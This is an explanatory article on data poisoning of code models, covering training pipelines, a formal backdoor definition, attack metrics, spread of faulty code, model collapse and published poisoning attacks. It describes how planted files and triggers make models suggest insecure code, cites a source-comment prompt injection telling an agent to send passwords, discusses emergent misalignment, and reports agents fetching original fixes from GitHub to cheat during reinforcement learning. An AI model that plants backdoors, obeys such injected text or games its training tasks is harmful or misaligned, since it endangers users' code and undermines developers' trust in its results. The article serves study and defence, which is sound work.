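# Data poisoning of code models and adversarial training as a remedy

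## How code models are trained and what it means to poison them

A code model is a language model trained to write, complete or analyse program code. Programmers use code models in two ways. As a completion tool, the model suggests the next lines while a person types. As a coding agent, it uses tools to open and edit files and run commands by itself. In both uses, what the model writes depends on the code and text it learned from. Most of that material comes from strangers, through public repositories (online folders where programmers keep and share projects), tutorials, documentation and forum answers, and nobody has checked all of it.

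Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering training data to change what a model learns. The idea is older than code models. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms.

### From public code to a coding agent

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives a fairly full account of how the Qwen Team at Alibaba, a Chinese company, trained a current code model. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter it. The team started with a general language model that had already gone through pretraining, the first and largest training stage, and continued pretraining it on trillions of tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol). The new material leaned heavily towards code. It included source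 files in 370 programming languages from GitHub, the best-known host of public repositories; pull requests, which are changes that a contributor proposes to a project; code reviews; and pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

At this stage the model mostly practises one task: given the start of a text, predict the next token. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, give the training objective for code generation as the negative log-likelihood. For a file of N tokens it comes to

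L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σₙ log P_θ(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where θ stands for the model's weights and xₙ for the n-th token. Training adjusts θ to make L small. If the model gives the token that really comes next a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the sum; at a probability of 0.1 it adds about 2.3. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the code works or whether it is safe. Suppose that most files in the corpus build their database queries in an insecure way. Then a model that expects the insecure version has a lower loss than a model that expects the secure one. Poisoning exploits exactly this.

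The Qwen Team also trained on a variant called fill-in-the-middle, in which the model is given the code before and after a gap and predicts the missing code. Completion tools need this because programmers rarely type only at the end of a file.

Training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. Some of the Qwen Team's examples were trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent at work. A separate agent played the user and ran the proposed code, and the team discarded answers that did not work. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Code suits this method because the scoring program can run tests. To get tasks, the team took pull requests that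 fixed bugs and split each into the broken code, the repair and the tests that distinguish them. It made roughly 800,000 more tasks by planting bugs in existing projects.

The team used this training to produce several specialised versions of the model. They then merged the versions' abilities into one model by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of "teacher" models.

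When the model works as an agent, its output has direct effects. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop. A surrounding program, called the harness, gives the model a context c_k, which contains its instructions, the list of tools and the history so far. The model outputs an action a_k, such as a command. The harness runs it and gets an observation o_k, such as the contents of a file. The harness then adds the action and observation to the context for the next step, c_{k+1} = c_k ⊕ (a_k, o_k), and the loop continues until the model ends the task. The harness often has the same permissions on the machine as the user, so a bad command can do as much damage as the user could.

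### Where outsiders can contribute

Pretraining is the stage most open to poisoning because anyone can create a repository, propose a change to somebody else's or put up a web page. In *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation*, Basic and Giaretta (2026) attribute the poisoning risk to the practice of gathering training data from unverified platforms. Developers clean the data they collect, but this mostly improves its form. The Qwen Team noticed that poor web pages may contain incorrect information, and had an older model rewrite pages into tidy text without advertisements and stray formatting. The score on EvalPlus, a test of short programs, rose from 54.38 to 63.09, but this large gain shows only that tidier text makes better training material. Because freer rewriting had introduced invented references, the team allowed only changes that preserved a document's content, so a wrong instruction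 in clear prose would probably remain.

Fine-tuning data looks more controlled because developers choose or generate it, but NIST points out that they may collect instructions and human ratings from large numbers of people. Users of coding assistants are also a source. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train its models on inputs, outputs and code snippets from Copilot users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opt out. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models starting April 2026* lists filenames, repository structures and feedback among the data. The policy excludes business and enterprise customers. GitHub states in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that it does not train on private repositories as stored, although a snippet may count as interaction data when it passes through Copilot during work on a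 private repository. Anyone with a free account could therefore contribute training data, though this falls far short of being able to steer a model.

Outsiders can also influence reinforcement learning, though the route is less obvious. When developers build a task from a public pull request, tests written by an outsider help determine which attempts earn a reward. The Qwen Team also left its agents connected to the network during this training because the agents had to read documentation and install packages. Late in training, the agents began using the connection to fetch the original fixes from GitHub, and the team had to block such commands. No attacker was involved, but the agents' cheating shows that text from the open internet can reach a model during reinforcement learning.

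Finally, an outsider can supply the whole model, since many developers start from weights that somebody else has trained and published. NIST calls an attack model poisoning when the adversary controls the model itself, and data poisoning when the adversary controls training samples. The two can occur together. Syros and colleagues consider an attacker who poisons the fine-tuning data, trains a model on it and then publishes the model for others to download.

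### A formal definition

Syros and colleagues define a backdoor, behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular feature is present in the input, in a form that also covers simpler kinds of poisoning. Take a clean set of training pairs

D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m)}

in which x is an input and y the output that the model should learn to give. In fine-tuning these are a request and its answer. In pretraining nobody divides the file in two, but any opening stretch can count as x and what comes after it as y. The attacker then settles three things:

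- a trigger map τ, which turns an input x into τ(x), the same input with the trigger inserted;
- a payload map π, which turns the right output y into π(y), the output that the attacker wants, such as an insecure line of code;
- a poison rate ρ between 0 and 1, which fixes how many pairs to corrupt.

From D the attacker picks a subset S with |S| = ρ|D| and forms the poisoned set

Dₚ = {(τ(x), π(y)) : (x, y) ∈ S}.

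The victim trains the model on D ∪ Dₚ, the union of the clean and poisoned sets. The clean pairs matter as much as the poisoned ones because they give the correct output for inputs without the trigger. A model that fits both sets therefore has to learn to produce the attacker's output only when the trigger is present.

With 10,000 clean pairs and a poison rate of ρ = 0.01, the attacker adds 100 poisoned pairs, and the victim trains on 10,100. The poisoned share of the training set is ρ/(1 + ρ), or 0.99 per cent here. That is almost the same as the rate, but at ρ = 0.5 the poisoned pairs make up a third of the training set. If the attacker overwrites existing samples instead of adding new ones, which NIST also counts as data poisoning, the share equals the rate. Papers differ in which figure they report, so a paper that reports a higher poison rate than another did not necessarily use more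 poison.

The definition overstates the attacker's control. Someone who plants files on the public web does not have D, does not know its size and cannot choose ρ. They control only the files they plant, which a crawler may not collect.

### Two measures of success

Let f(x; θ*) be the output of the model after training on the poisoned mixture. The attack success rate (ASR) is the probability that a triggered input yields the payload, and the false-trigger rate (FTR) is the probability that a clean input does:

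ASR = Pr[f(τ(x); θ*) = π(y)]

FTR = Pr[f(x; θ*) = π(y)]

In an invented example, a tester gives a model 100 programming requests that contain the trigger, and 84 of the answers contain the payload. When the tester removes the trigger from the same requests, 2 of the answers contain it. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore 84 per cent and the false-trigger rate (FTR) is 2 per cent. These estimates are rough because the samples are small. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 76 to 90 per cent for the ASR, and from under 1 to about 7 per cent for the FTR. The FTR range matters to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because a payload that appears in 7 per cent of answers to ordinary requests is much easier to notice than one that appears in under 1 per cent.

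A third number to report with these two is how often an unpoisoned model produces the same output. If the payload is a common insecure coding pattern that an unpoisoned model writes in 30 of 100 answers, an attack success rate of 84 per cent is a gain of 54 percentage points. The full 84 per cent is attributable to the attack only when an unpoisoned model would never write the payload.

Measured attack success also depends on the test prompts. At the lower of their two poison rates, Syros and colleagues measured success rates between 85.9 and 100 per cent on tasks resembling the training data, and between 32.7 and 63.4 per cent on unfamiliar repositories. In one condition, the model issued the harmful command in 41.3 per cent of triggered trials, but the command had its intended effect in only 32.7 per cent of them because it was sometimes garbled. Averages can also hide differences between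 repositories. In another condition, the 5 per cent false-trigger rate came entirely from one of five repositories, where the rate was 25 per cent.

### Four kinds of corruption

**Faulty code** is wrong or insecure by accident, with no intent to affect a model. The formal definition includes it in D, because "clean" there means free of attack, not free of mistakes. Familiar security flaws can appear in model-written code without a poisoning attack. Basic and Giaretta found 21 studies that identify specific vulnerabilities in such code, and 17 of them report injection flaws, in which a program passes unchecked input into a command, a query or a web page.

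**Untargeted poisoning** aims to make a model worse in general. The attacker leaves the inputs unchanged (τ changes nothing) and replaces good outputs with bad ones of any sort. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that it can usually be detected as a drop in ordinary performance measures.

**Targeted poisoning** without a trigger produces a chosen error in a chosen situation. Again τ changes nothing, but S now contains only certain pairs, such as requests to encrypt a file, and π substitutes a weak encryption method. Everyone who makes such a request is exposed, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything further. The change may barely affect the model's score on a general programming test, though a tester who asks about encryption will see it at once.

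**A backdoor** also hides the error from that tester, because the error appears only when a trigger is present. Someone must therefore put the trigger in the model's input. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data at the time of use. This requirement is less of an obstacle with a coding agent, since text in a file that the agent opens can be enough.

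Backdoors and targeted poisoning overlap. If the trigger is the use of a popular library, for example, victims supply it themselves in their ordinary work, and the attack fits either name. NIST cites research which found that backdoors cannot be distinguished from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Terminology also varies between papers. In their glossary, Chen and colleagues define a poisoned sample as containing a trigger, so their "data poisoning" covers only backdoors.

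The table gives invented counts for one insecure line of code to show how far measurement can distinguish the kinds of poisoning. It omits untargeted poisoning because that kind has no fixed payload to count.

| Model | Insecure line in 100 prompts with the trigger | Insecure line in the same 100 prompts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary code | 2 | 2 |
| Targeted poisoning, no trigger | 70 | 70 |
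| Backdoor | 84 | 2 |

A tester can detect the backdoor from the gap between the columns, but only if they know the trigger. Otherwise they see only the right-hand column, where the backdoored model and the ordinary one look the same. The counts also don't show whether anyone planted the bad code deliberately. If thousands of programmers had copied the same bad example in good faith, a model trained on their work might also have counts of 70 and 70.

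### Attacks that resemble poisoning

Poisoning changes a model's weights. Several other attacks lead the model or its user to the same bad line of code without changing the weights.

An adversarial example is an input altered at the time of use so that a trained model makes a mistake. For code, Chen and colleagues mention renaming variables and inserting code that never runs, which mislead the model while hardly changing what the program means. Of the 56 attack papers in their review, 40 deal with adversarial examples and 16 with backdoors. The two are easy to confuse because an odd variable name can serve as either an adversarial example or a backdoor trigger. An adversarial example exploits a flaw that no attacker planted, whereas a trigger works only because an attacker trained the model to respond to it. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to altered inputs while it learns, was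 first developed to defend against adversarial examples.

In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads during use. NIST explains that this is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. An example is a comment in a source file instructing a coding agent to send passwords to some address. A backdoor trigger may arrive in the same file, but it need not contain instructions because the response is already in the model's weights. One can often tell the two apart by giving the text to a model with a trustworthy training history, since the injection may well work on that model too but the trigger should have no effect.

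Malicious software packages are an older problem than model poisoning. An attacker publishes a harmful package under an inviting name, and anyone who installs it runs the harmful code. This attack does not depend on a model's training, and NIST leaves attacks that resemble traditional cybersecurity attacks to cybersecurity taxonomies. A poisoned model can also recommend such a package, in which case the recommendation is the payload and the harm occurs when someone installs the package.

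A false web page can affect a model's answers in two ways. If a search tool retrieves the page while the model is composing an answer, the falsehood enters the context and affects that answer. Once the owner corrects the page, or the search tool drops it, later answers are no longer affected. If a crawler collected the page for a training corpus, a correction comes too late for every model trained on that copy. The Qwen Team's corpus, for instance, runs to 30 September 2025, and the model learned from each page as it was when the crawler copied it. Only the effect through training is poisoning, and only if somebody set up the page for that purpose.

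### Two hard cases

A tutorial's author might switch off the checking of security certificates so that the example runs on any reader's machine. A model trained on the tutorial, and on the many projects that copied from it, may learn to switch off the check whenever it writes similar code. The effect is indistinguishable from that of targeted poisoning, which causes one error in one kind of situation without a trigger. Under the definition, however, the tutorial is faulty code, because nobody placed it to change what a model learns. If someone else reposted it on 200 websites so that models would pick up the habit, those copies would be poison, even though they match the original word for word. Examining the text alone therefore cannot separate the two. An investigator would need to know who posted the copies, when and why.

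The other case is a repository that a teacher has deliberately filled with security holes so that students can practise finding them. A crawler collects it along with everything else. The repository counts as faulty code rather than poisoned code, because poisoning requires an intention to affect models and the teacher added the holes for students. This is true even if the teacher knows that crawlers exist and does not care. A teacher who adds the holes in the hope that a crawler will collect them is poisoning, and some owners of code do alter it with that aim.

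How much harm the teaching repository does may depend on how the developer splits it into training examples. Its README probably warns that the code is unsafe. If the developer trains on single files, the vulnerable code is separated from that warning and looks like ordinary code. The Qwen Team also trains on whole repositories, with the files joined into one long text. The warning can then appear in the same context as the code, so the model could learn to associate the two.

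## What models learn from faulty code, and how it returns in later training data

A code model can learn insecure patterns even without an attacker, because the public code it trains on contains many mistakes. Training it to predict the next token leads it to reproduce a mistake about as often as programmers make it.

### Why a model repeats common mistakes

Suppose that programmers who reach a certain point in a program write an insecure line in a share q of cases and a secure line in the rest. If the model gives the insecure line a probability of p, its average loss at that point is

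L(p) = −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

The derivative is zero when p = q, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the programmers' frequency. A larger model or longer training can bring p closer to q, but q comes from the data. Post-training can shift the probabilities if it rewards secure code.

The way a tool picks its suggestions can then make a mistake more or less common. If it samples from the model's probabilities, a mistake that 60 per cent of programmers make appears in about 60 per cent of suggestions. If it always takes the more likely line, that mistake appears every time, while a mistake that 40 per cent of programmers make never appears.

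The probability also depends on the code that comes before. In an invented example, 5 per cent of database queries are insecure in the careful half of projects, and 60 per cent in the careless half. Without any earlier queries as evidence, the next query has a 32.5 per cent probability of being insecure. One insecure query earlier in the file raises the probability that the project is careless to 92 per cent, and the probability that the next query is insecure to 56 per cent. If the earlier query is secure instead, the probability that the next one is insecure falls to 21 per cent. A model that minimises its loss has to make the same adjustment, so it will tend to continue bad code with more bad code.

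Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, observed this effect in GitHub Copilot. They gave it a web application with a gap where a database query belonged. Of 25 different suggestions, 6 were open to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input runs as part of the database command. When they added a secure database function above the gap, none of 18 suggestions had the flaw, but when they added an insecure one instead, 17 of 18 did. Irrelevant changes also seemed to matter, as 13 of 23 suggestions had the flaw when there were spelling mistakes throughout the file. With samples this small, chance could explain the smaller differences, but hardly the jump from 0 to 17.

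### Early counts of copied mistakes

In the same study, about 40 per cent of the valid programs that Copilot produced contained the security weakness being tested, which is the best-known early figure for insecure completions. Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious solution could introduce a known weakness. They took most of the weaknesses from a list of the 25 most dangerous in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue run by the US organisation MITRE. Copilot completed each program up to 25 times, which gave 1,689 valid programs. The researchers checked each of these only for the weakness it was meant to test, partly with GitHub's scanner CodeQL and partly by hand.

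In the main group of 54 scenarios, the rate was 50 per cent for C programs and 38 per cent for Python programs. The scenarios were chosen because they were risky, so the overall rate of 40 per cent does not apply to everything Copilot wrote. However, the researchers ignored any second weakness in the same program, and they did not check whether the code worked as intended.

*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) studied ordinary mistakes, using Java bugs that sat in a single statement and were later fixed. After removing duplicates and bugs whose fixes came with other changes, the researchers had 16,899 bugs. They gave models the code up to each faulty statement and compared the continuation with the original bug and the fix. The largest model, OpenAI's Codex Davinci, reproduced the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times. It wrote something else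 in the other 10,180 cases. The researchers inspected a sample of these, and about 90 per cent were wrong.

Larger models did better only in some families. In the CodeGen family, the ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.94 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the largest, but Codex Davinci, with an estimated 175 billion parameters, still had a ratio of 1.96. Codex also gave the bugs and the fixes similar probabilities, so its confidence was of little use in telling them apart.

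The two-to-one ratio comes from unusually error-prone prompts, since every test case is a place where a human programmer had already made a mistake. Codex may not have memorised these particular bugs. Developers had fixed all of them by February 2019, before Codex's training data was collected, so it may well have learned the patterns from similar code elsewhere. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, reports that Asare and colleagues found much the same with real security flaws in C and C++ programs. Copilot was more likely to repeat a flaw than to write the corrected version, but it repeated flaws less reliably than human programmers would. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, up to GPT-4o, on bug-prone code and found that correct and buggy completions were almost equally common, and that 44 per cent of the bugs were identical to historical ones.

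Jesse and colleagues also improved the ratio of bugs to fixes without retraining. With comments generated from the corrected line, Codex Davinci produced 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes. Some of that gain presumably came from the hint in the comment, but comments generated from the faulty line also gave a better ratio than no comment, with 6,072 bugs and 3,880 fixes.

### How often current models write insecure code

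Models have improved since then, though less at writing secure code than at writing working code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) followed seven model families through three successive versions, up to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the study, 32 models wrote 380,800 programs for 119 tasks whose descriptions never mention security. Each program then had to pass ordinary tests and withstand an attack input. In every family, the newest version wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest version, but the gap between working code and secure working code did not close in any family.

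Some weaknesses barely declined. Most models still write code that allows log injection, where an attacker uses line breaks to forge entries in a program's log. The newest proprietary models even made some memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided. One plausible reason is that developers reward models for passing tests, as the Qwen Team did, and an insecure program can pass an ordinary test suite.

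According to the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) from Veracode, a company that sells security testing, the average model passes 56 per cent of its security tests, a figure that has not changed in four years. The best of the 11 newest models, GPT-5.5, reached 68 per cent. The two findings can be reconciled, because an average over more than 100 models can stay flat while particular families improve. The comparison within families is better evidence of whether an upgrade helps.

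Other recent studies give very different rates:

- In *Broken by Default* (2026), seven models from 2024 and 2025 answered 500 prompts each, and between 48.4 and 62.4 per cent of the outputs were vulnerable. Prompts about integer arithmetic did worst, at 87 per cent.
- *BaxBench* (2025) asks for complete server applications. *Beyond Passing Tests* puts the share of working programs that its attacks can break at around half.
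- *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested coding agents on tasks from real repositories. More than 70 per cent of their working solutions had exploitable vulnerabilities.
- *SecureForge* (2026) explicitly told frontier models to write secure code and gave them a scanner's guidelines. More than 13 per cent of the outputs still had a weakness.

Basic and Giaretta refuse to compare such rates because the tasks, data and methods differ too much, and the range here, from 13 to over 70 per cent, supports their decision. Testing whether faulty training data causes the faults requires a study that changes only the training data.

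### What happens when someone cleans the data

*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model writes less faulty code when faulty examples are removed from its training data. The researchers took 4.4 million Python functions with descriptions from The Stack, a public collection of source code, and checked them with Semgrep, a scanner that matches code against known bad patterns. Semgrep flagged 4.98 per cent of the functions, using 686 rules that mostly concerned security. The researchers then fine-tuned a small model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, on the full set. It wrote about 551,000 new functions, and Semgrep flagged 5.85 per cent of them. Next, they removed the flagged functions and those with syntax errors from the training set, and fine-tuned the original model again on what remained. When this second model was given the same tasks, Semgrep flagged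 2.16 per cent of its functions, and their functional correctness was similar to the first model's.

Cleaning removed about 63 per cent of the detectable faults with little downside. Some of the remaining faults probably came from the 2 trillion pretraining tokens, which the researchers did not clean. They also used the same scanner, Semgrep, to clean the data and check the output, so any flaws it cannot recognise stayed in the training set and went uncounted in the output.

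### When insecure code changes other behaviour

In the studies described so far, models trained on faulty code learned to write faulty code. Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes the experiment. The researchers took models already trained to be helpful and harmless and fine-tuned them on programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave harmful and hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

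Two control sets help to narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce it. Nor did the effect appear when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or testing a security scanner, although the answers were identical to those in the original set. The effect must therefore depend on the combination of request and answer. The model seems to have generalised from the harmful conduct of slipping vulnerable code to an unsuspecting programmer, which is absent when an assistant gives a teacher the same code on request.

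Giordani proposes another explanation, that fine-tuning erodes the earlier safety training and the model's older behaviour returns. To test this, Giordani compared three versions of one Qwen model: the pretrained version, the instruction-trained version, and the instruction-trained version after fine-tuning on insecure code. One test measured the probability each assigned to a reply in which an assistant wishes to kill humans who endanger it. The probability was low for the instruction-trained version and much higher for the other two, which had similar values.

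Giordani also compared the gradients, the directions in which training examples would push the model's weights. The gradients for insecure answers to ordinary requests were unrelated or even opposite to those for the same answers to teaching requests. This fits the erosion account, but it would also fit the idea that the model learns a malicious role. The opposition may also be partly an artefact, because Giordani subtracted a mean from the gradients before comparing them. If both groups shared one mean, any difference between them would appear as opposition. Giordani does not claim to have proved the cause.

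Later work by the same group is hard to explain by the erosion of safety training alone. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reproduces the abstract of their paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then answered questions on unrelated subjects as if it were living in the 19th century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A reader's comment below the post relays a possible explanation from the paper. Fine-tuning may favour the simpler rule, and "behave as in the 19th century" is simpler than "use old names for birds and be modern otherwise".

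The group also showed how somebody could exploit this. They wrote 90 harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, none of which identifies him on its own. A model fine-tuned on them took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. In another experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. The model adopted the bad Terminator's goals when it was told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set. The year worked as a backdoor trigger even though the training data never paired it with bad behaviour. A filter that examines training samples one at a time would be unlikely to catch either dataset.

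These findings do not show that ordinary faulty code in a training corpus makes models malicious. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on a purpose-built dataset in which an assistant answers requests with vulnerable code. In The Stack, about 95 per cent of the functions that Improta and colleagues scanned produced no warnings, and the flawed ones are not presented as an assistant's replies.

### How generated code gets back into the data

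When people publish a model's faulty code, later models may train on it. Basic and Giaretta cite GitHub's figure that Copilot generates about 46 per cent of code. Its share of a training corpus may be very different, because much code stays private and developers select what they collect. But faulty generated code does reach public repositories. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites work by Fu and colleagues, who found 43 types of security weakness in snippets from Copilot and two similar tools in GitHub projects. GitHub has also decided to train on Copilot users' interactions, including the model's outputs, so faults can enter training data without being published. In distillation, developers deliberately train one model on another's outputs, which can also carry faults over.

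Human review only partly interrupts the loop. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, also in *Beyond Passing Tests*, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. Jesse and colleagues warned in 2023 that copied bugs could pollute the training data of later models. The bugs that Codex reproduced had taken a median of 265 commits (recorded changes to a project) to fix, compared with 106 for the bugs where Codex wrote the fix. Crawlers have more time to copy bugs that take longer to fix.

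### Model collapse

Research on this loop began with text and images, and it focuses mainly on model collapse, the decline of models trained on the output of earlier models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains the set-up that Shumailov and colleagues studied in 2024. A first model trains on real data and generates a dataset, a second model trains on that dataset and generates another, and so on. Each step loses some information about the real data, and the model's parameters follow a kind of random walk.

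When models train on the output of earlier models, rare solutions tend to disappear first. Suppose one program in 1,000 handles an unusual case correctly, and the first model reproduces that rate exactly. If it writes 1,000 programs, the probability that none of them handles the case correctly is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, a second model that learns only from these programs cannot recover the solution. In the extreme case, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse, the model assigns all the probability to a single token.

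In this simple version, the share of programs containing a given mistake drifts up or down at random, but its average across many chains stays the same. A mistake found in 10 per cent of the original programs would die out in nine out of ten such chains and spread to every program in the tenth. Collapse therefore makes the code more uniform, but the code becomes more faulty on average only if models add faults of their own.

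Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the chain is unrealistic because nobody throws the real data away. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, collapse did not occur. Later work qualifies this result. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that the final model is worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that collapse persists even in mixtures of real and synthetic data. It suggests that every round may need fresh real data.

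The dispute is partly about what "collapse" means. Keeping the old data can prevent collapse if the word means that errors grow without limit, but may not if it means any loss compared with purely real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* itself warns that researchers use the term in different ways. Code poses a further difficulty because the original data is itself flawed, so an archive of human code preserves mistakes along with rare techniques.

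### Whether filters can stop the decline

Code is easier to check than prose because a computer can compile it and run tests. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested how much some simple filters help. They trained four small code models for five rounds, each on its own output, with no fresh human code. In each round the current model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. Some filters were external and checked either that Python could compile the program or that it met fixed rules on length and repetition. The others used the model's own scores to keep the highest-scoring quarter of 20,000 programs.

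The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems with tests. For each group of filters, it includes the variant with the highest final pass rate.

| Model | Start | No filter, round 5 | External filter, round 5 | Model's own scores, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
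| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model lost more than a third of its starting score under every filter. A compile check does not catch programs that compile but give the wrong answer. For the Qwen model, the compile check raised the share of selected programs that passed an execution check from 33.4 to 89.8 per cent, yet the model's score fell from 37.2 to 9.8.

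Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external checks, and they have a theoretical argument for it. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) the probability that the filter accepts it. The accepted programs then follow the distribution

q(c) = p(c) · r(c) / Z

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. If r is the same for everything that the model writes, it cancels out and q = p, so the filter changes nothing. A model that scores its own work can drift into this state as it comes to rate all its typical output alike. The argument is sound, but the table is weaker support than the conclusion suggests. Self-scoring ended highest on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. On MBPP+, a second set of problems, two of the four did best with no filter. None of the filters ran test suites, so the experiment leaves open how well a filter for correct behaviour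 would do.

### A worked illustration

A small model of the loop shows what a filter has to achieve. Let f(t) be the share of faulty programs in the data on which generation t trains. A share g of the next generation's data is generated code, and the rest is human code with a constant fault rate h. The number a is the fault rate of the generated code that stays in the data, divided by the fault rate of the data its model learned from. Then

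f(t+1) = (1 − g) · h + g · a · f(t)

The numbers below are invented, with h = 10 per cent and g = 0.5. The first case uses a = 1.2, close to the ratio of 5.85 to 4.98 that Improta and colleagues measured before cleaning. In the second case, filtering lowers a to 0.6.

| Generation | Fault rate with a = 1.2 | Fault rate with a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
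| 3 | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| In the long run | 12.5% | 7.1% |

The long-run value comes from setting f(t+1) equal to f(t):

f* = (1 − g) · h / (1 − g · a)

This holds as long as g · a is below 1. The rate settles at 12.5 per cent because human code holds it down. This effect weakens as the human share shrinks. With a = 1.2 and 80 per cent generated code, the rate settles at 50 per cent. At 90 per cent generated code, g · a is 1.08 and the formula has no stable value, though a constant a would stop being realistic long before that point. If a is exactly 1, the rate stays at h for any mixture that still contains human code, so more generated code does not raise the fault rate by itself.

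To lower a from 1.2 to 0.6, a filter has to reject faulty programs more often than sound ones. In the first generation, 12 per cent of the unfiltered programs are faulty. To reduce this to 6 per cent, the filter must accept faulty programs at about 0.47 times the rate at which it accepts sound ones. Strictness alone does not lower the fault rate, because a filter that rejects three quarters of both faulty and sound programs leaves it at 12 per cent.

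a will also differ between kinds of fault. Tests can filter out programs that give wrong answers, but most of the working solutions in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* were exploitable, so passing tests is weak evidence of security. A developer who filters by tests alone might have a = 0.6 for wrong answers and a = 1.2 for log injection. If both faults started at 10 per cent in the example, wrong answers would fall towards 7.1 per cent while log injection would rise towards 12.5 per cent.

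## Attacks that teach a model to suggest insecure code

A code model tends to repeat what is common in its training data, so an attacker can plant files that make an insecure line look like normal practice. A scanner can easily find these files if the line is in plain view, so researchers have built attacks that hide the line from scanners, and others that make the model suggest it only to the intended victims.

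### Insecure examples in plain code

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) planted insecure code in the training data of two code completion models. One was based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other was Pythia, an older design that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. They trained both on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. They assumed that the attacker could add files to this collection and had a copy of it or of something similar.

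The attacker tried to make the model suggest three insecure choices. One was ECB, an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext, which reveals patterns. Another was SSLv3, an outdated protocol for securing connections. The third was password-based encryption with too few rounds of hashing, which makes passwords easier to guess. For each choice, the attacker took 800 ordinary files and inserted a line of code that used it. Some versions of the attack needed up to 1,600 more files with correct code, to keep the model accurate elsewhere. Repositories in the dataset had 89 files on average, so these 800 to 2,400 files were very roughly 0.3 to 1 per cent of the training files.

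The attack's success varied widely. In the GPT-2 model, the low number of hashing rounds became the top suggestion in 75.7 per cent of test files, up from 0.4 per cent. ECB rose from 0 to 16.2 per cent, while SSLv3 fell from 2.8 to 0.8 per cent. In Pythia, SSLv3 rose from 0 to 59.5 per cent and ECB hardly changed. The poison did not lower either model's accuracy on ordinary completions.

*Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues, 2024) tested targeted poisoning without a trigger on models that turn an English description into a short piece of Python. The dataset had only 823 pairs of descriptions and code. In 20 training pairs, 2.9 per cent of the training set, the researchers replaced secure code with an insecure equivalent and left the description unchanged.

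They then gave each model 33 or 34 new descriptions of the kind they had targeted and checked the answers by hand. None of the answers was insecure before poisoning. Poisoning raised the share of insecure answers to between 12 and 41 per cent for two small pretrained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and to between 6 and 9 per cent for a model trained from scratch. With up to 40 poisoned pairs (5.8 per cent), the highest share was 81 per cent.

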